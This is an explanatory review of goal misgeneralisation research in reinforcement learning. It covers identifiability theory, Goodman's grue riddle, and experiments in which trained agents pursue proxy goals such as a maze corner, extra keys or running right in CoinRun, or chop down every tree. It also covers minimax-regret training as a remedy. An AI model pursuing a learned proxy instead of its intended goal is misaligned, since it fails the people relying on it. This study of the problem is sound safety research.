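| Cheese in top-left corner, with walls | Top-left corner in 10 moves | Top-left corner in 10 moves | Stuck below the second row |

The walled level is entirely novel, but it does not distinguish an agent that pursues the cheese from one that pursues the corner. Whether a level is a good test therefore depends on which hypotheses the researcher wants to separate, and not only on whether the level is novel.

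### Whether a distinguishing level always exists

For many pairs of reward functions, a level that separates them is certain to exist. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a researcher who chooses several environments and watches an agent act optimally in each. The environments have the same states but can differ in what the actions do and in the discount factor. Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions have different optimal policies in at least one such environment, unless the functions become identical when rescaled so that the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1. For example, this rescaling turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

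Amin and Singh use the term "experimental unidentifiability" for ambiguity that a further experiment could remove. They use "representational unidentifiability" for ambiguity that no experiment can remove, including the choice of units and the possibility that the agent is indifferent because its reward is the same everywhere. Indifference is consistent with any behavior, so nobody can refute it or use it to predict what the agent will do.

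Amin and Singh's result requires the reward to depend only on the state, which excludes shaped rewards like those in the corridor. The researcher must also be free to decide what every action does, and some of the necessary environments might have very strange actions, such as ones that carry the mouse across the grid in one step. Amin and Singh also show that when the researcher can only choose from a fixed list of environments, a greedy method that picks the most informative one at each turn is close to the best possible.

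Later work measures informativeness in different ways. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that picks environments by "maximin Bayesian regret", which favours those where even the best single policy would lose a lot of return because the reward is uncertain. In the mouse's training level this loss is zero, because one route serves both goals. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports gridworld experiments that measure the remaining uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities over reward functions. When the odds between the cheese and the corner are 1 to 1, the entropy is 1 bit. It falls to 0.47 bits at 9 to 1 and to 0.015 bits at 729 to 1.

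These methods separate hypotheses that disagree somewhere the researcher can test. Hypotheses that disagree only outside that range pose a harder problem, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in what he called the new riddle of induction. The University of Notre Dame's *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* describes someone who has seen a thousand emeralds, all green, and concludes that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is either green and observed before a certain time, or blue and not observed before then. All thousand emeralds are grue as well as green. If observed instances always confirmed a generalisation, they would confirm equally well that all emeralds are grue, and so that any first observed after that time will be blue.

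We can construct the same kind of hypothesis about the mouse. Suppose a researcher tests it in all 576 novel states of the 5 by 5 grid and it goes to the cheese every time. This fits the hypothesis that it wants cheese, but it also fits the hypothesis that it wants cheese in grids up to 5 by 5 and the top-left corner in larger ones. The likelihood ratio is 1 in every state, so the 576 tests can't distinguish these two hypotheses, just as the training level couldn't distinguish wanting the cheese from wanting the corner. Testing the mouse in a 6 by 6 grid can refute the second hypothesis, but not a version in which the switch happens at 7 by 7.

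Goodman's argument about emeralds implies that we can't dismiss the switching hypothesis as artificial just because it mentions grid size, since whether it does depends on the language. Suppose "chorner" means the cheese in grids up to 5 by 5 and the corner in larger ones, and "corneese" means the reverse. Then the switching hypothesis says simply that the mouse always wants the chorner. Describing a mouse that always wants cheese now requires mentioning grid size, because it wants the chorner in small grids and the corneese in large ones.

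According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle shows that learning by induction requires distinguishing "projectible" predicates, such as green, from non-projectible ones, such as grue. Goodman proposed that predicates become projectible through entrenchment, meaning that people have often used them in successful predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this solution is inadequate, so the riddle has no agreed answer.

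Unlike Goodman's emerald collector, a researcher who tests a trained agent can draw on knowledge of how it was trained. To pursue the chorner, the mouse's policy would have to respond to grid size in a particular way, and training on a single grid size never rewarded it for that. This is a reason to consider the hypothesis very unlikely before testing, but it is an assumption about the learning method, and the 576 tests provide no further support for it.

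A contrived hypothesis should not start with too low a probability, because trained networks often do behave differently when their input changes in ways that seem irrelevant to people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested some of their agents in batches of 122 levels with the same walls and starting cell but a different cheese position in each. Some agents had "blind spots", cheese positions where they did poorly. "It wants the cheese unless the cheese is in one of these cells" describes such an agent better than "it wants the cheese", even though it sounds as contrived as Goodman's examples.

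### A wrong goal or a lost mouse

A mouse that gets stuck in the walled level may have the up-and-left habit, or it may be pursuing the corner but never have learned to go round a wall, since its training grid had none. Because failure fits both explanations, the test is much more informative if the mouse succeeds. A single step to the right is enough to refute the habit hypothesis.

The researcher can narrow this down with control levels that have walls but still leave a route going only up and left. If the mouse fails those too, walls in general probably confuse it. If it passes them and gets stuck only where it must step right, it is more likely to have the habit, although it might still be unable to plan a detour.

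Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one agent. In a three-dimensional environment, the agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order while an expert bot showed the way. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully round the obstacles and followed the bot, although each wrong sphere reduced its reward. This showed that it had learned a wrong goal. The wrong goal also lowered its score more than the capability failure did. An agent that did nothing or acted at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, but the one that followed the bot scored well below zero.

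The two failures also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, the same improvement could make the outcome worse, because the agent would plan more competently for the wrong goal. For example, a mouse that pursues the corner instead of the cheese will miss the cheese in more levels once it learns to go round walls.

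A researcher who considers only the corner and the cheese as possible goals can easily draw too strong a conclusion, because the mouse may be wandering at random. Suppose the mouse starts in the centre of the open grid, with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The cheese and the top-left corner are equally far away, so a mouse that wanders at random is equally likely to reach either first. If the mouse reaches the top-left corner first in three independent trials, the odds for the corner against the cheese are 729 to 1, but the odds for the corner against random wandering are only (0.9/0.5)³, or about 5.8 to 1. The researcher can therefore be almost certain that the mouse doesn't want cheese and still have little evidence that it wants the corner rather than wandering at random.

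Recording the route as well as the destination gives much more evidence. A wandering mouse has four equally likely moves at each step, and six of the 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four moves lead from the centre to the corner. It would get there in the minimum of four moves only about 2.3% of the time. If a mouse that wants the corner gets there in four moves 90% of the time, one such run multiplies the odds that the mouse is seeking the corner rather than wandering by about 38.

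Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked whether their agents were competent by scoring them on the proxy goal, which they had never used as a reward in training. After training, they counted how often the mouse reached the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Agents that collected little cheese generally reached the corner, so they had not broken down. This check was harder in a third environment, where the mouse collects keys and spends them to open chests. The researchers found the proxy goal hard to define there, so they measured how many keys the mouse was carrying. The test levels had only three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

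A researcher with no particular proxy in mind can check whether the agent's choices are consistent. For each of their agents, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that the difference between two scores determined how often the agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. An agent that chose at random would not be so predictable. But consistency doesn't establish that an agent has the goal a researcher ascribes to it. Even a competent mouse may go to the wrong cell because it has a wrong belief about where the cheese is.

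Shah and colleagues require several of these checks for a convincing example of goal misgeneralisation. The agent must behave well in training and badly in the new setting, where it must still show clear capabilities and perform some non-trivial task almost as well as possible. A mouse that repeatedly bumps into a wall fails the last requirement, unless bumping into the wall is counted as its goal.

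### Explanations that come after the result

Someone could always say that an agent was pursuing an objective, because people can find a reward function for almost any behaviour once they have seen it. Suppose the researcher moves the cheese to the top-right corner and the mouse ends up in the middle of the left-hand edge, where nobody expected it. The researcher then proposes that the mouse wanted that cell all along. A mouse that wanders for a long time is equally likely to be in any of the 25 cells, so it has a 0.04 chance of being in this one. The new hypothesis gives this outcome a probability of 0.9, which seems to favour it over wandering by 22.5 to 1.

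This figure is wrong because the researcher would have made the same proposal about any other cell. The fair comparison is between wandering and the hypothesis that the mouse wants *some* cell, with each of the 25 equally likely in advance to be the target. If a mouse that misses its target is equally likely to end up in any other cell, the probability of its ending up in any given cell is also 0.04 under this hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the run is no evidence that the mouse has a goal.

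The researcher can still use the result to choose what to test next. If the mouse starts somewhere else and goes to the same cell again, this confirms a specific prediction that could have failed. The odds against wandering are then about 20 to 1, based entirely on the new run.

Langosco and colleagues followed this approach in CoinRun. When the coin was not at the end of the level, their agent usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. They described its goal as "move right", but conceded that other goals might explain the same behaviour, such as running towards the tall wall where the coin had always been. To distinguish these two goals, they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent pursuing the wall should stop there or come back to it. Their agent kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall.

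They had also examined the component of the agent that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, before passing through it. Someone relying on this internal evidence alone would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

The result is strong evidence for "move right" over "move to the wall". It does not show that "move right" is the best possible description, because the test compared only those two. It also does not favor "move right" over other hypotheses that predict running through the wall, such as a habit of pressing the button for "right".

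### How far a passed test reaches

In a small enough grid, a researcher can test every state. If a mouse with a fixed policy goes to the cheese from all 576 novel states of the 5 by 5 grid, then "it seeks the cheese" completely describes where it goes in open grids of that size. This result also rules out the corner hypothesis.

Most environments are too large for researchers to test every state, so they test a sample. Suppose the mouse always fails in ten of the 576 states and succeeds in the rest. If the researcher tests 100 states chosen at random, there is about one chance in seven that the sample includes none of those ten and the mouse gets a perfect score. A perfect score on 100 random states therefore supports the claim that the mouse succeeds in almost all of the 576, but not that it succeeds in every one.

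Outside the range of the test, the support depends on the assumption that the mouse will behave as it did in the tested states. This assumption is more plausible for a 6 by 6 grid than for a maze with locked doors, and more plausible for an agent trained in grids of many sizes than for one trained only in 5 by 5 grids. To base a claim about larger grids on evidence, a researcher has to test the mouse in larger grids.

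## What trained agents did when the goal and its proxy were separated

Researchers began running such tests on trained neural networks in 2021. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) presented four cases in which an agent stayed competent in changed levels but pursued something other than the rewarded goal. They wrote that nobody had demonstrated this before. The fuller paper by Langosco and colleagues adds measurements.

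All four cases use Procgen, a set of arcade-like games with randomly generated levels. The agents see the screen as pixels. Langosco and colleagues normally trained each agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, so no agent could succeed by memorising a path. The walls and backgrounds varied from level to level, and only the feature under study stayed fixed.

### Cheese that never left the corner

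In the first maze experiment, a mouse was trained with a reward for reaching cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed randomly in the changed levels, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had suggested the experiment in 2020, so the two hypotheses, that the mouse would learn to seek the cheese or the corner, existed before anyone trained it.

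The training mazes are evidence against the idea that the mouse learned only to step up or right whenever possible. Langosco and colleagues generated them with Kruskal's algorithm, which joins cells until exactly one route connects any two. Such mazes have many dead ends, where a mouse with only that habit would often have got stuck. jbkjr and Langosco nevertheless first explained the result by the simplicity of the actions involved, as if the mouse had just learned to move up and right. A reader, adamShimi, objected that finding a corner of a maze seems much more complex than always moving right. The later paper calls the corner a "location proxy" instead.

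Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random inside a region in the upper right, and varied the size of that region from 1 to 16. When the region is larger than a single cell, the cheese is outside the corner in some training levels, so a mouse that goes only to the corner sometimes misses it. Somewhat to the researchers' surprise, the agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Agents trained with larger regions did perform better when the cheese could be anywhere.

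The corner hypothesis clearly explained the mouse's behavior better than the cheese hypothesis did, but Langosco and colleagues did not test the corner hypothesis further. For example, they could have walled off the corner to see whether the mouse would wait as close to it as possible or go for the cheese instead. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw similar corner-seeking in agents trained on mazes where the cheese was rarely outside the corner.

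### A familiar colour or a familiar shape

In the second maze experiment, the goal object was placed randomly throughout training, so position cannot explain the mouse's behaviour. In the version that jbkjr and Langosco describe, the goal was a yellow gem. The changed levels contained a yellow star and a red gem, so the mouse had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. They report, without giving a count, that the mouse almost always went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner.

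In the later paper's version, described earlier, a mouse trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs in which the only route to the gem led through the red line. Colour was the better hypothesis in both versions. It is unlikely that the mice simply found gems easier to reach or more attractive, since the first mouse passed over a gem for a star.

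Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek tested the colour hypothesis further in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first found that, in the original levels, shrinking the picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it made lines invisible about 50% of the time but gems only about 20% of the time. If the two happen independently, the gem is the only visible object in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of levels, and the line is the only visible object in 10%. A mouse with no preference, which goes to the object it can see and picks at random when it can see both or neither, would then reach the gem first about 65% of the time. The 89% is still well above this, but the preference was weaker than it looked.

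Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects so that all stayed visible, and used 5 by 5 mazes without dead ends. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels. A competent agent crossed an invisible object by accident on about 20% of its trips to a line, so they treated a rate of 80% as a full preference. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before, though several had no preference.

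When the researchers next replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents now preferred the line, which they should not have done if they were seeking yellow things. The likely reason is that computers store each pixel's colour as red, green and blue values, and yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent that uses only the green values cannot distinguish a green line from the yellow line it was trained on, while one that uses only the red values barely detects the green line and goes to the gem. Both agents do equally well in training, and the random seed determines which of them training produces.

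If this explanation is right, agents that favour green lines over red ones should also favour the yellow gem over a red line, because a red line is dark in the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents, this time on black backgrounds, and found that the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second, less than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape after all.

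The hypothesis that the agent seeks yellow therefore matched the agent's behaviour on the first changed level but not on the second. The hypothesis that replaced it, that each agent seeks a different colour channel, passed a test but left much unexplained.

### More keys than chests

Matthew Barnett proposed the Keys and Chests environment in 2019. The agent moves through a maze, picks up every key it touches, and uses one key to open each chest it touches. It earns a reward only for opening chests. Barnett suggested training the agent where chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. The number of keys then limits how many chests the agent can open, and an agent that gathers every key will come across chests along the way, so collecting keys and opening chests require nearly the same behaviour.

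He hoped that the agent would learn to collect keys for their own sake. In levels with many keys and few chests, it would then spend all its time on keys and earn nothing. To check this, he proposed hand-coding two more agents, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, and seeing which one the trained agent resembled.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in levels with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in levels with twice as many keys as chests. In a test level with four chests and eight keys, four of the keys are useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it also tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and wasted the rest of the episode there. An agent that had learned to collect keys only to open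 chests would have had no reason to pursue keys it already had.

Barnett's prediction was partly right. The agent collected useless keys, but it also opened chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests", but they added the second half of that description after the result. adamShimi suggested instead that the agent first collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. A level with more keys than the agent could collect in the time available would distinguish the two readings, because the agent would open no chests if adamShimi is right and some if Langosco and colleagues are. Langosco and colleagues report neither this test nor the comparison with hand-programmed agents.

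How much reward the agent lost under the intended goal is also less clear than in the maze with the cheese. Its average reward was much lower in the test levels than in training, but the highest possible reward may also differ between the two, because the number of chests an agent can open is limited by both the number of keys and the number of chests. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a detour of 50 steps reduces the value of a later chest by only about 5%, so the agent loses a lot only when it runs out of time, as it did when it chased the keys in its inventory.

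### A coin that moved

The best-known of these experiments used CoinRun, a platform game rather than a gridworld. The agent trained on levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

Shah and colleagues replicated this with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. They ran the trained agents for 1,000 episodes with the coin in various places and again with the coin invisible. The average reward was nearly the same in both cases, so the agents collected coins only by accident.

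Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels, and 2% was enough to improve the result greatly. adamShimi read the published chart as showing that failures fell to about a third, and noted that agents also died or got stuck more often as the share of levels with randomly placed coins rose. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere. The mouse in the maze needed much more variety in training before it stopped heading for the corner.

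Jacob Hilton, who had studied the internal workings of CoinRun agents, commented that the agent was without doubt best described as trying to reach the end of the level rather than the coin. That settles the comparison between those two goals, but not what the agent treated as the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this with the end wall that the agent could walk through. They tested the remaining hypothesis on a further shift only in CoinRun, one of their four cases. For the others, they considered it enough to show that a plausible proxy goal existed.

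Hilton's other comments concern a separate part of the first report, in which jbkjr and Langosco examined a published model from Hilton's earlier work. They found that when the coin was in an unusual place, it generally no longer raised the model's estimate of future reward. Hilton pointed out that the model had trained on the original version of CoinRun, whereas the test levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks some grey squares in the top left of the screen. Either the coin's new position or the missing squares could have affected the model.

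He also asked whether the network no longer detected the coin, or still detected it but gave it less weight. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but an agent that cannot recognise a coin away from the wall has a problem with perception, while one that recognises the coin and runs past it has a different goal.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

In all of these experiments, the researchers had to rearrange the level for the test. Shah and colleagues produced a similar shift in a gridworld just by letting the agent run longer.

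The Monster Gridworld has 14 by 14 cells and starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and both the monster and the shield disappear. The monsters chase the agent, and each has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent cannot outrun them for long. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

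The researchers trained some agents on episodes of only 25 steps. Monsters are almost always present throughout episodes that short, so two hypotheses fit good behaviour in training. The agent may value shields only while there are monsters, as intended, or it may always value shields more than apples. Shah and colleagues note that the training data contained enough information to separate the two, because the agent sometimes received a reward for eating apples but never for picking up a shield. But an agent with the wrong preference would still have performed well, so training would have done little to correct it.

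The test episodes lasted 200 steps. The agents often destroyed all the monsters, and agents trained on 25-step episodes had hardly seen the kind of states that followed. Shah and colleagues compared them with agents trained on episodes of 100 and 200 steps. For each training length, they trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each.

The 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step agents, which had seen levels without monsters in training, behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both these groups picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent that moves at random, so they were no longer seeking shields.

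Neither of the original hypotheses describes the 25-step agents well. They kept collecting shields when no monsters were left, but less consistently than an agent that always puts shields first. Shah and colleagues place them in the middle of a spectrum between the two goals. This description is hard to refute, because a researcher can choose how much the agent values a shield relative to an apple after seeing how many of each it collected. It could be tested by estimating that relative value in one set of levels and using it to predict behaviour in another, for example with twice as many apples. Shah and colleagues did not report such a test. A simpler test would be to start the agent in a level without monsters, to see whether it collects shields only after being chased.

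### Novel states when learning never stops

Every experiment so far had a training phase and a test phase. In Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld the agent never stops learning, and nobody ever resets its world. It moves around a grid of 10 by 10 cells that starts with ten trees, and it earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. New trees grow in random empty cells, but more slowly when fewer are standing. With n trees left, and n below 10, the chance of a new one is

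r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

In the long run, the agent cannot chop more trees than grow. If it keeps nine trees standing, it can chop up to about 0.29 trees per step, but if it keeps only one, it can chop less than a third of that. If it chops the last tree, the next takes a million steps to grow on average. The best policy is therefore to chop freely when trees are plentiful and hold back when they are scarce.

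Because there is no separate test phase, Shah and colleagues count everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as its training data. A state is then novel if the agent's history so far contains nothing like it, and it stops being novel once the agent has learned from it. The same grid with two trees can be novel early in the agent's life and familiar later.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so it nearly always saw about ten trees. Getting better at chopping then always brought more reward, which is consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". As the agent improved, it cut trees faster than they grew, leaving only one, two or three in the grid. With so few trees, the two goals require different behavior.

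To see what the agent did there, Shah and colleagues measured its "affinity" for trees at several points in its life. They placed a given number of trees on a grid, let it act for 200 steps, and compared its return with those of a random policy and a greedy policy that always goes for trees:

affinity = (agent's return − random return) / (greedy return − random return).

Affinity is 0 for an agent that chops no more than a random one and 1 for an agent that chops as much as the greedy one. When the trained agent's reward first peaked, its affinity was well above 0 even with one to three trees left. It then cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the grid it ran in, and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone. By the end, its affinity was near 0 with up to six trees and rose sharply from seven, and the grids usually held six to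 nine trees. Shah and colleagues plot one randomly chosen run and report that other seeds behaved the same way. When they set the minimum growth rate to zero, neither the trees nor the reward came back.

The agent's behavior when trees became scarce fits the goal "chop as fast as possible". But an agent that wanted as many trees as possible in the long run, and didn't yet know that scarce trees regrow slowly, would have done the same. So would one that knew this but cared little about later rewards. The affinity measurements cannot separate these explanations, because trees reappeared immediately during them and they recorded only how eagerly the agent chopped at each number of trees. Researchers could test further by giving the agent experience of slow regrowth before it becomes skilled at chopping, then checking whether it still destroys the forest.

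Amy Andrews set out to replicate the experiment in *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), a course project. Shah and colleagues had not released their code, so she rebuilt the environment from their description, with more elaborate graphics. Her agent was learning to chop trees after about 100,000 time steps, but she had not yet tried to reproduce the deforestation.

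### How much arranging the examples needed

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, and that these examples therefore provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. When a reader asked how much work it had taken to get the results, one of the researchers answered from memory.

In Monster Gridworld, the researchers set out to train an agent that would keep collecting shields because shields had mattered so much in training. This took a lot of adjustment. The first agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. Some agents also moved almost at random, perhaps because apples and shields were so densely packed that planning a route brought little benefit.

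Tree Gridworld began as a version of Monster Gridworld in which learning never stops. The agents typically did not learn to collect shields, and after trying for quite a while to fix this, the researchers removed the shields and kept only the tree chopping. They also dropped many other ideas that never produced a clear enough result. The agent that followed a bot through the wrong sequence of spheres needed no such adjustments, since other researchers had built it for a different purpose.

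The researchers named the shield hypothesis before they saw the result, so they did not invent it afterwards as an explanation. The number of discarded environments also does not change what the final agents did in the final environment, where they collected shields they no longer needed. But a success rate across environments would have to include the discarded ones, and nobody recorded them systematically. To measure this properly, Shah and colleagues suggest taking many features that stay fixed during training, varying each of them in a test, and counting how often the agent turns out to have learned the wrong goal.

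## How often training must separate the goal from its proxy

A designer who wants to prevent goal misgeneralisation needs to know what share of training levels must separate the intended goal from its proxy. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, separating them in 2% of levels helped greatly in CoinRun, but the mouse in the maze needed far more variety. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied the question more generally, with two theorems and then experiments in three gridworlds.

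This situation is called a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*. The agent trains on one collection of levels and is deployed on another. A share α of the training levels are C-distinguishing, meaning that an agent that pursues the proxy goal optimally can lose more than C in reward on the true goal. In deployment, that share rises to β. The definition requires only that 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1, but the worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. The mouse then almost never sees cheese outside the corner in training but almost always does in deployment.

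### Why a nearly optimal policy can have the wrong goal

Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximise the expected return over the training levels. Because real training time is limited, Abdel Sadek and colleagues model training as finding a policy whose expected return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. They also scale the rewards so that every return lies between 0 and 1.

Their Theorem 1 states that if α is at most ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best return under the true goal.

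The proof constructs such a policy one level at a time, which is possible because the agent can see which level it is in. The policy pursues the proxy goal in every level. In each C-distinguishing level, it does so in a way that loses more than C. In the other levels it loses nothing, because whatever is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In training, a share α of the levels are C-distinguishing, and the policy loses at most 1 in each of those. Its expected loss is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment the share is β, so the policy loses more than βC on average.

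Suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.05, β = 1 and C = 0.8. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 in training, well within the tolerance of 0.05. In deployment, where every level is distinguishing, it loses more than 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A loss this large is realistic. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.999 and end each episode after 128 steps, so a mouse that sits in the corner loses at least 0.999¹²⁷, or about 0.88, even if the cheese is at the end of a 128-step route.

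Theorem 1 shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible but not that it is likely. A mouse that goes to the cheese in every level is also within the tolerance, since it has no loss, and the theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce one mouse rather than the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they did not model inductive bias, which would determine which one training produces.

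The theorem also does not imply that training is safe once α exceeds ε. If α rises to 0.1 in the example, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses more than 0.08 in training, which is outside the tolerance. But a mouse that ignores the cheese in only half of the distinguishing levels loses at most 0.05, which is still within the tolerance.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Rare levels have little effect on an average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose a different training objective, minimax expected regret. Regret is the return that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the same level. An adversary, which in practice is another part of the training program, chooses the distribution of levels Λ on which the agent's regret G is highest, and training looks for a policy π that makes this worst case as small as possible:

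min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

If the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, its regret is high in exactly the levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects those levels until the mouse learns to do better. The designer doesn't need to know that the corner is a proxy.

They prove in Theorem 2 that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever α is. The adversary could have chosen the deployment levels, so the policy's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is 0, because an agent that sees the level can act optimally in every level. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore loses at most ε in deployment. With ε = 0.05, the mouse loses at most 0.05 instead of more than 0.8. Since the adversary can also put all its weight on one level, the same limit applies to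 each level separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee only in proportion to its error.

The adversary needs to maximise regret, which is 0 in an unsolvable level. An adversary that minimises return instead favours levels where walls cut off the cheese, and no policy can learn anything there. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary in the corner environment, for most values of α about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents performed badly even in levels where the goal and the proxy coincided.

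The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see the whole level. If a mouse in some levels must choose between two closed boxes, one of which contains the cheese, its worst-case regret can't be lower than about 0.5. A mouse that goes to visible cheese only half the time in all other levels is still minimax optimal, because its worst-case regret is no higher. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) explains that once the agent reaches the bound everywhere, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by letting the agent see the whole maze.

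### Three gridworlds and a fixed mix of levels

All three of their environments are mazes of 13 by 13 cells, in which each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
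| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with α ranging from 0.00001 to 0.1, and with α = 0 and α = 1 for comparison. They then tested every agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. This made β close to 1 but not exactly 1, because the generator sometimes puts the cheese out of reach or in the same place as the proxy. A perfect score was therefore impossible, so the return of the agents trained with α = 1 is the benchmark for the others.

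The standard training method, domain randomisation, draws new levels from the same fixed mix throughout training. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained this way misgeneralised unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. The threshold was also about 10% in Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in Cheese on a Dish.

Even a small percentage here amounts to many training levels. Each run in the two cheese environments lasted 200 million steps, with 256 mazes running in parallel for 128 steps at a time. If every maze gets a new level every 128 steps, a run includes about 1.6 million levels. At α = 0.01, the mouse in Cheese in the Corner would have seen about 16,000 levels from the distinguishing generator, and it still misgeneralised.

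Training for longer helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.001, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing misgeneralisation after the first 200 million steps. This is consistent with Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower values of α, even 1,500 million steps of domain randomisation did not match what most regret methods achieved in 200 million.

### Where the regret methods held and where they failed

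Real training programs can't search every possible distribution of levels, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations. Prioritised level replay (PLR) samples levels from the fixed mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096 levels. The agent trains only on levels from this store. ACCEL does the same but also randomly changes stored levels and keeps the altered versions if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments on Cheese in the Corner, these changes could move walls or the mouse's starting cell, but not the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make many variants of a distinguishing level once it had found one, but it couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

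Both methods require the best possible return in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways of getting it. The "oracle" estimator calculates it exactly, by finding shortest paths in the cheese environments and by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection in Keys and Chests. The "max-latest" estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved so far in that level.

In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of regret method and estimator prevented misgeneralisation at α = 0.01, where domain randomisation failed, and some did so at lower values. ACCEL with the oracle estimator remained robust in all three environments at every positive α tested. At the lowest, one training level in 100,000 came from the distinguishing generator, or about 16 new levels in a whole run of Cheese in the Corner. PLR with the max-latest estimator was the least robust of the regret methods overall.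 All the regret methods did worse as α fell, because the adversary has few distinguishing levels to store when they are rarely generated. Theorem 2 would predict no such decline under ideal training.

The comparison isn't quite equal, since the regret methods have the agent play extra levels just to estimate regret. They took about 80 minutes per run in the cheese environments, compared with 40 for domain randomisation. But the extra time alone is unlikely to explain their advantage, given the run of 1,500 million steps.

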